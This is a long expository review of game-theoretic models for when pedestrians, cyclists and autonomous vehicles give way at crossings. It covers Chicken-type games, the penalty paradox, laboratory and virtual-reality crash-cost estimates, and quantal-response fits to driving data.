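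Averaging AVs and human drivers into one vehicle, though, assumes that they always do the same thing. In a proper Bayesian game each type chooses for itself, so the AVs stop and the human drivers may go. Suppose that every human driver goes and the cyclist cannot tell which type is approaching. If p is the AV share, riding gives her 20p − 500(1 − p) and waiting gives her 3p + 8(1 − p). She prefers to ride only if p is above 508/525, or 96.8%. Doubling her crash penalties raises this threshold to 98.3%. Her crash penalties therefore affect the prediction, and at an AV share of 90% she may still wait while human drivers go, an outcome that averaging rules out.

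Kwiatkowska and colleagues also analyse the encounter as a psychological game, in which a player's payoff depends on what she expected as well as on what happens. They multiply the cyclist's payoffs by the probability she assigns to the type of vehicle that turns up. They also make "nature", which picks the type, a player that is indifferent between the types. This produces two new equilibria. In both, 14/17 of vehicles are AVs and the cyclist waits. In one, the vehicle always goes, and in the other, it stops about 97% of the time. Because nature is indifferent, the model gives no reason to expect a real fleet to settle at 14/17. The second equilibrium still illustrates how a chance of about 3% that the vehicle goes can deter a cyclist who regards a crash as 25 times as bad as a clear ride is good.

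Yoo and Slavkovik's pedestrian is uncertain about something else, namely whether the approaching AV puts people outside it or its own passengers first. Let a be her payoff for a collision, c her payoff for going while the AV yields and e her payoff for waiting. If the first kind of AV stops for her and the second kind doesn't, going is worthwhile when the share of the first kind is at least

(e − a) / (c − a).

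This threshold is 1 minus the one from the earlier formula. Yoo and Slavkovik don't assign numbers to the payoffs, but with the values from the opening table (c = 0, e = −1 and a = −10), she needs at least 90% of AVs to put her first. If a crash is as bad as 100 waits, she needs 99%. Her crash penalty changes her own behaviour here because the mix of vehicles doesn't depend on what she does.

Below the threshold share of outsider-first AVs, the pedestrian always waits. Above it there are two equilibria, one in which she waits and both kinds of AV go, and one in which she goes and only the outsider-first AVs stop. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest keeping the outsider-first share close to 1 but below it, so that the remaining AVs deter people from crossing at will. But in the second equilibrium she walks out in front of every vehicle, including the ones that don't stop. At a share of 90% she is hit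 in one encounter out of ten, which is an acceptable gamble in the model because a crash is only ten times as bad for her as waiting.

The paper states that when a crash is more severe, more outsider-first AVs are needed to deter risky crossing, which is hard to reconcile with its own formula. In the model, those AVs make crossing worthwhile, so a more severe crash raises the share of them needed before a pedestrian will step out.

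The passenger-first AV is one case where the size of the crash penalty matters. It loses less by crashing (−0.1) than by stopping (−0.2). Increasing its crash penalty by 0.2, to 0.3, makes stopping the better response to a pedestrian who goes, so the AV ranks the outcomes as the outsider-first type does. Any crash penalty above 0.2, the loss from stopping, produces this same ranking.

### Pedestrians who can count on the car to stop

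In the mixed equilibrium of the opening table, raising the car's crash penalty makes the pedestrian go less often. If the car's penalty rises from 10 to 100 and the pedestrian's stays at 10, she goes one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, and the car goes as often as before. This contradicts Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will dominate streets full of AVs, if the prediction means that people will take advantage of the AV's high crash penalty.

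Millard-Ball's argument depends instead on the car's commitment to stopping. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes crossing without a signal as an instant estimate of the odds of survival, and a car that is sure to obey the law removes the doubt from that estimate. Millard-Ball points out that a good way to win at Chicken is to be someone who would rather die than swerve. An AV can't behave like that, so a pedestrian can make it stop by stepping into the road or looking as if she might.

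A car with a modest crash penalty and a firm rule to stop would be just as easy to exploit. The pedestrian's choice depends on how reliable the rule is. If a crash is as bad for her as a million short waits, crossing in front of the car is worthwhile only if the chance that it fails to stop is below one in a million. The prediction is therefore strongest where people trust the technology almost completely, or where they value their own safety less than a planner would.

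He expects the same between AVs, where one could cut in front of another and rely on it to brake. He suggests that planners could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement or stepping up enforcement against jaywalking, or could accept the change and give dense streets over to people on foot. None of these measures involves the AV's crash penalty. Fences and enforcement change the pedestrian's options or payoffs, which are the parts of the game that still affect the outcome when the car always stops.

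### Do people respond to their own penalties?

Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about the claim that a penalty doesn't change the behaviour of the person who bears it. Tsebelis (1989) defended the claim in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, using the example of a speeding driver and the police. The driver wants to speed only when no police are around, and the police, to save effort, want to enforce the limit only when people are speeding. For any fixed pair of choices, one side would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

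The driver's payoffs determine how often the police enforce the limit, and the payoffs of the police determine how often drivers speed. If a driver gains 1 by speeding unobserved and loses 9 by being caught, compared with obeying, the police enforce the limit one time in ten. If the loss rises to 99, they enforce it one time in a hundred, and drivers speed as often as before. Rewarding people for obeying the law has no effect on speeding either. Tsebelis calls the usual view, that a higher fine reduces speeding, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats a rational opponent as a fixed risk.

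Some evidence from outside the theory supports this. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies did not find less crime where punishments were higher. One would expect this result if inspectors inspect less when the punishment goes up.

However, Tsebelis stated the result for games with no pure equilibrium, but Chicken has two pure equilibria, which makes a large difference to what happens after a penalty changes. In the police game, a higher fine first makes drivers slow down. The police then enforce the limit less, and drivers speed up again. Tsebelis expects these adjustments to settle at the new mixed equilibrium.

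At the cyclist's crossing, the same process starts with cyclists riding 6.3% of the time and the driver's crash penalty rising to 2,000. Going is now a very bad choice for drivers, so they stop. Cyclists respond by riding more, which gives drivers even more reason to stop. The process ends in the pure equilibrium where cyclists ride and drivers stop, far from the mixed equilibrium, in which cyclists ride 0.7% of the time. The heavier penalty therefore does change drivers' own behaviour. To reach the new mixed equilibrium, cyclists would have to become more timid just as drivers became more careful, and it is hard to see why they would.

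The case is different for two similar cars at an unmarked junction, where nothing tells the drivers who should go first. They can't settle on a pure equilibrium, and if drivers go too often, yielding becomes more attractive to everyone. The mixed equilibrium is then a more believable prediction. But a heavier crash penalty there usually applies to both drivers, so both go less often and the odd result doesn't appear.

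Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the theorem itself fails when the policymaker moves first. When everyone moves at once, they found that it holds only if the options are discrete and the payoff changes are small enough. All three conditions are doubtful on a road. A manufacturer fixes an AV's programming long before the encounter, and a driver can ease off by any amount rather than just going or stopping.

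A second traffic game in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' paper illustrates the condition about small changes. A pedestrian decides whether to jaywalk while a car with right of way keeps its speed or slows down. Her penalty for crossing is a constant, μ, times the probability that she crosses, and it represents her fear of being caught. In the equilibrium where both randomise, the car slows three times out of four and she crosses half the time when μ is 2. Solving for other values shows that she still crosses half the time at every μ below 4, while the car goes from slowing half the time when μ is 0 to nearly always as μ approaches 4. Beyond 4 this equilibrium disappears, and at 5 the only one left has her waiting.

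In ordinary Chicken, a crash penalty can't remove the mixed equilibrium, however large L becomes. A fine like the one in the opening example can remove it, because the fine lowers g below y.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a working paper on tax evasion, adds the objection that the players' payoffs are not independent, so it is misleading to change one and hold the rest fixed. This also applies to traffic, where a faster car makes a crash worse for the cyclist and usually leaves the driver with more guilt and in a worse legal position. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied to his critics with two further models, one in which neither side has complete information and one with more than two strategies, and found the same result in both.

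Experiments have mostly contradicted the prediction that higher penalties don't deter offenders. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested it in two laboratory experiments in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. They concluded that punishment does deter, because people don't work through how inspectors will respond to their own change in behaviour. Kim's simulation in *System Dynamics Model For A Mixed Strategy Game Between Police and Driver* gave a compatible result. The equilibrium took a very long time to appear, and in the meantime a higher penalty could make drivers comply.

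The same thing happens in games unrelated to crime. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play this and other games only once. With symmetric prizes, choices were close to the equilibrium. They then made one player's prize for one of the winning combinations much larger. Players with the large prize chose the action that could win it much more often, although in equilibrium only their opponents' choices should change.

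Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found similar departures across a range of two-by-two games. They explained the data very well by combining risk aversion with quantal response, a model in which people choose better actions more often but also make mistakes. In this model, a player's own payoffs do affect that player's choices.

These experiments are a fair test of the step that produces the odd result, because that step is the same in all of these games. This holds even though no participant risked being hit by a car, and matching pennies, like the police game, has no pure equilibrium. Real players seem to consider their own payoffs first. If raising a human driver's crash penalty changes only the cyclists' predicted behaviour, the modeller should question the equilibrium assumption before believing the prediction.

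### Allowing for unexpected behaviour

A Nash equilibrium is hard for an engineer to use in practice because it assumes each player knows exactly how likely the other is to go. Lanzetti and colleagues' strategically robust equilibrium relaxes this assumption by having each player choose the action with the best worst-case payoff when the other's behaviour can differ from what is expected by up to a distance ε. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε is 0, and when ε is large, each player guards against everything the other could do. In a game with two actions, ε is the amount of probability that might shift from the expected action to the other one.

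In the opening table, when the car is going and the pedestrian is expected to yield, she might still step out with probability ε. The car's worst-case expected payoff is then −10ε if it goes and −1 if it yields, so it keeps going while ε is below 10%. With a crash penalty of 100, it keeps going only while ε is below 1%. These limits match the formula's values for q, but here they determine the car's own choice, so a heavier penalty makes the car itself more cautious. Above the limit, both players yield and nobody moves, because the table has no moderate option between "go" and "yield".

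In Lanzetti and colleagues' example, the AV can keep its speed, slow down or stop. With ε below 0.03, the Nash equilibria remain, including the one in which the AV keeps its speed while the family waits. From 0.03, an equilibrium in which the AV slows down while the family waits replaces that one. The equilibrium in which the AV stops and the family crosses disappears at 0.11, leaving slowing down while the family waits as the only equilibrium up to 0.65. From 0.66, the AV stops and the family also waits. If 3% of families cross unexpectedly, slowing down already gives the AV a higher average payoff than keeping its speed, with less variation.

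Lanzetti and colleagues think most human drivers would slow down too, but they offer no driving data to support this. The method also works on games like Tsebelis's. In an inspection game between a worker and an employer, both players' payoffs rose as ε increased from 0 towards 0.5.

The engineer still has to choose ε, but unlike a crash penalty, ε corresponds to how often people on the street step out when they seemed to be waiting. The crash payoffs still affect the choice between slowing and stopping. Stopping gives the AV a payoff of 0, so a switch from slowing to stopping at an ε of about 0.66 implies that its penalty for a low-speed collision with the family is only about half its reward for getting past them slowly. If that penalty were ten times the reward, stopping would have a higher expected payoff than slowing down once ε passed 1/11, or about 9%.

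## Laboratory crossings: how many seconds a collision appears to cost

Instead of inventing a crash penalty, a modeller can watch people cross and look for the penalty that best explains when they give way. Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln have tried this with a board game, with people walking towards each other, in virtual reality and with a real vehicle. All their experiments use the Sequential Chicken model, which Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) introduced in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*

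### The rules of Sequential Chicken

A pedestrian and a car approach the point where their paths cross. Each path is a row of boxes, numbered by distance from that point. On every turn, both players choose at the same moment to go slow (one box) or fast (two boxes). They can't stop, swerve or signal, but each can see where the other is.

If both players end a turn in box 0 or box 1 of their own paths, they crash and each loses U_crash. The crash zone is two boxes long because a fast player could jump over a single box. A player who gets through without a crash loses only the time it took.

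Soni and Fox measure all payoffs in seconds, so they only have to estimate U_crash. If U_crash is 100 seconds, a player would accept a delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a certain crash, or up to 1 second to avoid a 1% risk of one.

The model first calculates values for the positions nearest the crossing point, then works backwards. Every pair of positions is a two-by-two game, and the payoff in each cell is the value of the position that comes next.

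These games usually have several equilibria, so the model also needs a rule for choosing one. Where possible, Fox and colleagues discard the equilibria that treat two identical players differently. They then mix the remaining strategies and let each player adjust repeatedly to the other's average behaviour until both stop changing. Soni and Fox give both players the same payoffs, which leaves exactly one mixed equilibrium in each state.

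### The last two turns in numbers

Suppose a turn lasts one second and U_crash is 3 seconds. A slow move covers one box instead of two, so it delays the player by half a second. Both players are three boxes away. The table shows one player's payoff in seconds.

| Three boxes away | Other goes slow | Other goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slow** | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| **Go fast** | 0 | −3 |

If both go fast, they land in box 1 together and crash. If both go slow, they land in box 2, and any move from there takes both into the crash zone, so they crash one turn later. They avoid a crash only if one goes slow and the other goes fast.

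Let s be the probability that the other player goes slow. Going slow then gives −0.5 − 3s on average, and going fast gives −3 + 3s. These are equal when s is 5/12, or about 42%. If both players go slow with that probability, each player's average payoff is −1.75 and they crash slightly more than half the time.

That −1.75 goes into the table for the previous turn, when both were four boxes away.

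| Four boxes away | Other goes slow | Other goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slow** | −2.25 | −1 |
| **Go fast** | 0 | −3 |

If both go slow, each loses half a second and arrives at the position worth −1.75. A player who goes slow while the other goes fast has to go slow again on the next turn to stay clear, and loses a full second. In this equilibrium each player yields with probability 8/17, or 47%. Farther out, the probability is 27% at six boxes and 11% at eight. Soni and Fox describe the probability as rising towards one half as the players get closer.

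The last moves contain little information about U_crash. At three boxes, raising it from 3 seconds to 100 raises the probability of yielding only from 42% to just under 50%. U_crash has a bigger effect on how far away people start to yield. Raising it from 3 seconds to 30 moves the same pattern outwards by five or six boxes, or a little over a metre with the 0.2-metre boxes that Soni and Fox used for pedestrians. A small error in where people begin to slow down can therefore change the estimate of U_crash tenfold.

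### Does a car have to risk a crash?

In this equilibrium both players sometimes keep going fast, so there is always some chance of a crash. Fox and colleagues conclude that this chance can't be zero if road users signal only through their positions. As in Millard-Ball's argument, a pedestrian who is sure the car will yield has no reason to wait. Camara and Fox state in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation* that a car that always yields will never get anywhere in a series of encounters with pedestrians, so its makers must program it to collide deliberately with a small probability.

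This conclusion depends on choosing the mixed equilibrium. Nobody crashes in the pure equilibrium where the car goes and the pedestrian waits, although she still has to believe that the car wouldn't brake for her. Soni and Fox also point out that if the boxes were very small and both knew each other's positions perfectly, there would be no contest, because one would always be slightly closer and would go first.

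On real streets, too, pedestrians exploited automated vehicles less than the theory predicts. Automated minibuses that stopped for anyone in front of them ran for several weeks in La Rochelle and Trikala. After a few days, some pedestrians began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours according to Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*. That is a nuisance for passengers, but far from every pedestrian taking priority every time. Some people did it just for fun rather than to save time. More people might learn to take advantage over several years, but most pedestrians evidently had some reason to wait other than a calculated threat of being hit.

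### Board games and walking pairs

In the first experiment, 16 people played Sequential Chicken in pairs at a table, without walking (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*). Both players started ten boxes from the crossing. On each turn, they each secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed their cards at the same time.

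Each pair played three games in which they were supposed to avoid a collision and cross quickly, as if on their way to work. They then played three more for chocolate. The first to cross got two chocolates and the second got one, but neither got any if they collided. Pairs collided more often when playing for chocolate.

The researchers tested many combinations of a crash cost and a value for one turn of time, and looked for the one that made the observed moves most likely, allowing for some random moves. The ratio of the two numbers, which gives the cost of a crash in turns, was about zero in both versions of the game. Camara and colleagues suggest that the board game made people think about winning and losing, and note that a real crash usually costs millions of times more than a second of commuting.

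In Camara, Cosar and colleagues' *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, 18 staff and students formed nine pairs, and each pair played the game five times by walking on a grid of 0.4-metre squares. An experimenter called a turn about every two seconds, and a laser scanner tracked the players. The fitted values were −30 for a crash and 45 for a turn, so a crash was equivalent to losing two-thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds.

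The researchers give three reasons for such a low value. The players knew the laboratory was safe, some may have treated the game as a race, and bumping into a fellow volunteer is less unpleasant than bumping into a stranger.

In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020) then let pairs walk freely towards the crossing point from six metres away. Tracking errors left only 14 usable games from six pairs. The researchers divided the recordings into turns of 0.09 seconds and found that participants treated a crash as about as bad as a delay of half a turn, or 0.04 seconds, which is so low that it is hard to believe.

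In seconds, the crash cost was about 30 times smaller than in the previous experiment, mostly because the researchers made the turns 22 times shorter. In turns, it fell only from two-thirds of a turn to half a turn, and the researchers treat the two findings as alike. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this work, gives the cost for the walking pairs as around 3 seconds, which matches neither original result.

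### Crossing in virtual reality

Virtual reality let people experience a collision without getting hurt. Eleven participants wore headsets and tried to cross a road as they would in everyday life. A car approached from 40 metres away at 30 km/h. It used Sequential Chicken to choose its speed every 0.02 seconds and could slow to 15 km/h, but never stopped.

Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, recorded 55 encounters in virtual reality, and the pedestrian crossed first in nine. The fitted cost of a crash was 7.5 turns of 0.02 seconds each, or 0.15 seconds. They concluded that virtual reality was more realistic than the earlier experiments because people now cared more about a crash than about losing a turn. But 0.15 seconds is less than the 1.3 seconds from the walked board game.

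The 2021 paper appears to reanalyse the same 55 encounters, this time counting six in which the pedestrian crossed first. The best-fitting payoffs were now −330 for a crash and 0 for time. Camara and colleagues read this as people caring 330 times more about avoiding a crash than about saving a turn. If time is worth nothing, though, no number of seconds saved could offset a crash. They acknowledge that their data may be too weak to distinguish −330 from minus infinity.

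Two further experiments, with nine and six people, mainly aimed to find the driving style that felt most natural. One used the same road and car. The other used a park path and a small vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h. Pedestrians crossed in 34% of encounters with the small vehicle and 9% with the car, but the fitted payoffs were again −330 and 0 in both experiments. Since the payoffs didn't change when people crossed almost four times as often, we can't learn much from them about how people weigh a crash.

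The participants' behaviour is better evidence. In the first experiment, people slowed down very soon after seeing the car and usually let it pass, so a virtual car at 30 km/h seems to make people cautious. They didn't know it was automated, so the result doesn't show whether they fear AVs more than human drivers.

### A real vehicle at 0.2 metres per second

Soni and Fox's experiment used OpenPodcar2, a small one-passenger AV. Its firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. Participants had to put one foot in each floor tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5.

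The vehicle predicted when it and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths met. If one would clearly get there first, the vehicle drove on. Otherwise, it played Sequential Chicken, choosing between full and half speed every half second. Soni and Fox say they based the vehicle's U_crash of 100 seconds on previous studies, but the fits above are either far below 100 seconds or have no upper limit.

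The experimenters had turned off the vehicle's ability to treat the pedestrian as an obstacle. A safety operator on board held down a switch that cut power to the motors when released. In written instructions, the experimenters told participants that the vehicle would try to pass in front of them or let them pass, like a human driver. If the operator had to intervene, the participant would count as "dead" and that crossing as failed.

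Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. The operator started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian got through first and further away after a pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests, but it makes the pedestrians' 57% share of wins weak evidence of how assertive they were. Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and vehicle were due at the crossing at about the same time. Pedestrians immediately slowed down in 150 of these, or 26%.

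Soni and Fox compared the best-fitting U_crash of 3 seconds with values of 2, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The cumulative probability that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at four metres to almost one near the crossing point, and the model fit this curve closely.

The model fit poorly at distances under one metre. It predicts that pedestrians will yield about half the time, but almost all of them did. One likely reason is that real people can stop or step off the line, but players in the model can't. Soni and Fox consider the mismatch unimportant in practice because most people yield long before they get that close. It matters more when the model is used to predict near-crashes.

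| Experiment | Data | Estimated cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Board game at a table | 8 pairs | About 0 seconds |
| Board game on foot | 9 pairs, 5 games each | 1.3 seconds |
| Free walking | 6 pairs, 14 games | 0.04 seconds |
| Virtual reality, first analysis | 11 people, 55 encounters | 0.15 seconds |
| Virtual reality, second analysis | 11 people, 55 encounters | No upper limit |
| Real vehicle | 27 people, 572 conflict states | 3 seconds |

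Soni and Fox found 3 seconds surprisingly small, since they would expect people to value a real collision at millions of seconds. They suggest that participants trusted the safety operator. Three people made the operator stop the vehicle, and all three later said they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The vehicle was also too slow to do much harm. The model measures losses in time, but the instructions set no time penalty for a failed crossing, so participants may have lost no time even by "dying".

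Their third explanation is that the model can count an uncomfortable near miss as a crash, because the pedestrian's two crash boxes cover 0.4 metres. The fitted 3 seconds would then partly reflect discomfort.

It is also hard to treat this as the pedestrians' own crash cost, because the fit assumes that both sides have the same U_crash, although the vehicle's was 100. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's crash cost determines how often the other yields, so the pedestrians' behaviour, taken literally, would reflect the crash cost they attributed to the vehicle. Accounts of the model with unequal costs don't resolve this. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* reports that the weaker player yields more often, while Soni and Fox report that the pedestrian yields as often as before and the stronger vehicle yields less.

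### Discomfort in place of a crash

Sequential Chicken requires a threat, but the threat doesn't have to be an injury. For someone who weighs risks by their average loss, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million seconds deters as much as a certain loss of one second. An AV could therefore replace the threat of a very rare crash with a small penalty that it imposes often.

The *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* review mentions sounding a horn and spraying water as possible penalties, but explores driving close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. It starts from the anthropologist Edward Hall's distances for personal space, in which the intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres. The intimate zone is about as deep as the pedestrian's crash boxes in Soni and Fox's experiment, which makes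 the discomfort explanation plausible.

Camara and Fox connect these zones to what each party can still do to prevent a collision. The car can't stop in time if it is closer than

d_crash = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. The pedestrian can get across without relying on the car to brake if it is further away than

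d_escape = vt_p + wv/v_p,

where t_p is her reaction time, v_p her walking speed and w the width of the car. Between these distances, her safety depends on the car's decision to brake.

If a car 1.8 metres wide approaches at 4 metres per second, a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, both have reaction times of one second and the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, the car can't stop in time when she is less than 5.0 metres away. She can get out of its way herself when it is more than 9.1 metres away. Between those distances, she has to trust it to stop. When the car moves at walking speed, the formulas reproduce the size of Hall's social zone to within 4%.

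This roughly indicates where a car's approach will start to feel threatening, but not how many seconds the discomfort is worth. Soni and Fox propose fitting separate penalties for entering the personal zone, entering the intimate zone and making contact. Their experiment used one penalty for everything, so its result is compatible with the discomfort theory but doesn't confirm it. The threat might also wear off if people learn that the car always stops after coming close, and coming close leaves the car less room for error.

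The legal position is unclear too. The review warns that courts could treat a deliberately programmed fatal collision as murder, and finds almost no precedent for machines that intentionally harm the public even slightly. The UK Law Commission has considered the model in its work on automated vehicles.

### Comparing the estimates with official values

Governments already convert both deaths and delays into money when they decide which road projects are worth building. For deaths, the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses the value of a statistical life, the amount it assigns to small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets this at $14.2 million. For travel time, USDOT recommends values based on a percentage of hourly income. California's transport department,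 Caltrans (2026), lists the federal value as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel.

Dividing the value of preventing one death by the value of an hour gives about 650,000 hours, or 2.3 billion seconds. Federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting, which would halve this figure, but a factor of two makes little difference when the figure is this large.

Not every collision is fatal, so the next step is to multiply by the chance of death. For cars at 30 and 45 km/h, the table uses the World Health Organization rates from Michieli and Badia's simulation. The chances for the slow vehicle are assumptions. Including injuries would increase the values in every row.

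| Collision | Chance of death | Expected cost in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 45 km/h | 50% | 1.2 billion |
| Car at 30 km/h | 10% | 230 million |
| Vehicle at 0.2 m/s | 1 in a million | 2,300 |
| Vehicle at 0.2 m/s | 1 in a billion | 2.3 |

Soni and Fox's 3 seconds is about 80 million times smaller than the official figure of 230 million seconds for being hit at 30 km/h. Participants had good reason to think the risk was tiny, because an operator was ready to cut the power, so the gap doesn't show that pedestrians hardly care about their lives. The 3 seconds would match the official values if contact with the slow vehicle killed about one person in 800 million. The virtual-reality estimate with no upper limit is compatible with 230 million seconds, but equally with any other very large number.

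A laboratory value could make a real car accept far too much risk. A controller with a U_crash of 3 seconds would accept up to a one-in-six chance of a collision to save half a second. With the 100 seconds that Soni and Fox gave their vehicle, the limit would be one in 200. With the official values for a car at 30 km/h, it would be about one in 470 million.

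## Payoffs fitted to driving simulators and street observations

Sequential Chicken has only one payoff to estimate, the penalty for a crash. Researchers using driving simulators or street video usually estimate several at once, such as how much people value crossing sooner, how strongly an approaching car deters them and how much weight they give to the right of way.

### Estimating weights from choices

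They begin by writing each payoff as a weighted sum of things they can measure. A pedestrian's payoff for going might be

w₁ × (seconds saved) − w₂ × (1 / seconds until the car arrives),

where the second term stands for danger and grows as the car gets closer. The weights w₁ and w₂ are unknown. A choice rule converts the payoffs into a probability of going, and a computer then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

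Suppose two pedestrians went and a third waited. Under one set of weights, their chances of going are 90%, 80% and 30%, so the chance of these three choices together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Under another set, each has a 60% chance of going, so the chance of the same choices is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 14%, and the first set fits better.

In a game, the pedestrian's choice also depends on how likely she thinks the driver is to yield, which video can't show. In *Smart Interaction*, Zhang and Fricker (2022) guess both players' probabilities, find the best-fitting weights given that guess, use those weights to recalculate the probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. This method assumes that people's expectations of each other are right on average. Arbis and Dixit (2019) used a similar procedure earlier for drivers merging onto a freeway, and checked the fitted models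 against separate data.

### Quantal response

The choice rule has to leave room for mistakes. If people always picked the action with the higher payoff, a single pedestrian who did otherwise would make that set of weights impossible. Many of these studies therefore use quantal response, which also helped to explain the matching-pennies experiments. In its usual form, a player goes with probability

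P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD)),

where D is the average payoff from going minus the average payoff from yielding, and λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 players might as well toss a coin, and as λ grows the predictions approach a Nash equilibrium.

In the opening table, a crash has a payoff of −10 and a wait has a payoff of −1. If the pedestrian goes 37% of the time, the car averages −3.7 by going and −1 by yielding, so D is −2.7. With λ at 0.2, the formula gives the car a 37% chance of going too. The game is symmetrical, so these probabilities are an equilibrium.

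If the car's crash penalty doubles to 20 and the pedestrian behaves as before, the car's average payoff for going is −7.4, D falls to −6.4 and the car goes only 22% of the time. The pedestrian then goes more often, which makes the car go even less often, and they settle with the car going 16% of the time and the pedestrian 47%.

| | Car goes | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium, both penalties 10 | 10% | 10% |
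| Mixed equilibrium, car's penalty 20 | 10% | 5% |
| Quantal response, both penalties 10 | 37% | 37% |
| Quantal response, car's penalty 20 | 16% | 47% |

Under quantal response, the heavier penalty makes the car more careful and the pedestrian bolder, as most people would expect. The percentages are far too high for a real street, because players make many mistakes at a λ of 0.2. But at any λ above zero, a player's crash penalty affects that player's own choice.

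Choices alone can't separate λ from the size of the payoffs, because doubling every weight and halving λ leaves every choice probability unchanged. The weights therefore have meaning only relative to one another.

### Linked simulators in Leeds

*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared mixed equilibrium with a behavioural alternative. The researchers linked a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. Thirty-two driver-pedestrian pairs met 40 times each, half the time at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked one. Each encounter began with the car 3 to 7 seconds away. They told both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe.

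People differed a lot. At the zebra crossing, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time, however close the car was, while three never went first at the unmarked crossing.

Kalantari and colleagues tried two payoff tables. The first comes from an earlier model and combines the time people lose by waiting with a risk term, 1 divided by the car's time to arrival. The second, their own revision, removes the risk term for anyone who lets the other pass, increases it for anyone who goes without priority, and allows a standstill to have a worse payoff than giving way.

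They solved each table for the mixed equilibrium and again with a behavioural model called the dual accumulator. In this model, both players start with no preference. Each repeatedly works out what its actions are worth, given what the other seems likely to do, and adjusts its probabilities. Once both players' probabilities settle, they satisfy the quantal response formula above.

The model that combined the revised payoffs with the behavioural solution did best. Its prediction error was 70% lower at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones than that of the baseline, which used the earlier payoffs and the mixed equilibrium. These figures combine the effects of both changes, but the choice rule clearly mattered at unmarked crossings, where the revised payoffs gave the most accurate predictions when paired with the behavioural solution and the least accurate when paired with the mixed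 equilibrium.

Kalantari and colleagues fault the mixed equilibrium because each player's strategy depends only on the opposing player's utilities. The baseline's formula for how often the pedestrian goes first includes the vehicle's time but not the pedestrian's. They doubt that a different payoff table could fix the method.

A statistical model with no game in it came second, ahead of three of the four game models. It predicted the pedestrian's choice from the car's arrival time, the pedestrian's waiting time and the type of crossing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the mixed equilibrium than for game theory.

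The winning model also had more freedom to fit the data, because its payoff weights were estimated separately for every pair. Kalantari and colleagues warn against comparing models with different numbers of free parameters on accuracy alone, though their model also did best on measures that penalise extra parameters. A bigger worry is that several weights ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges. The researchers report that widening the ranges led the algorithm to a worse fit. A wider range still contains the old solution, so the best possible fit can't get worse, and the search was probably getting stuck before it found that fit.

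Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, then tested the models on sensor recordings from real streets in Leeds. The results were similar, but the differences between the models were smaller.

### What happens when both go on a real street

Zhang and Fricker filmed 1,437 encounters at Purdue University campus crosswalks that had "yield to pedestrian" signs but no signals. Their payoffs depend on both parties' speeds and distances. The table shows their values for an average encounter, with the pedestrian's payoff first.

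| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 2.74, 1.86 | 0, −1.07 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1.49, 1.86 | 1.49, 7.84 |

The driver loses surprisingly little when both go. He gains about 6 by going instead of yielding if the pedestrian waits, and loses about 3 if she crosses. He therefore does better to go unless the chance of her crossing is above 67%, and hardly anyone would accept so high a chance of hitting a person.

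This is because the cell represents what Zhang and Fricker call a conflict, in which the pedestrian chose to cross and the driver didn't yield, rather than a collision. At their model's final probabilities, this happens in about 45% of encounters, and the pedestrian or the driver almost always gets past in time.

The table lists the pedestrian's payoff for waiting as 1.49, which looks wrong. The fitted payoff is 1.92 minus 0.024 for every foot between the pedestrian and the car, or 0.09 at the average distance of 76 feet. With a payoff of 1.49, crossing is worthwhile only if the driver is at least 54% likely to yield, but with 0.09, a 3% chance is enough.

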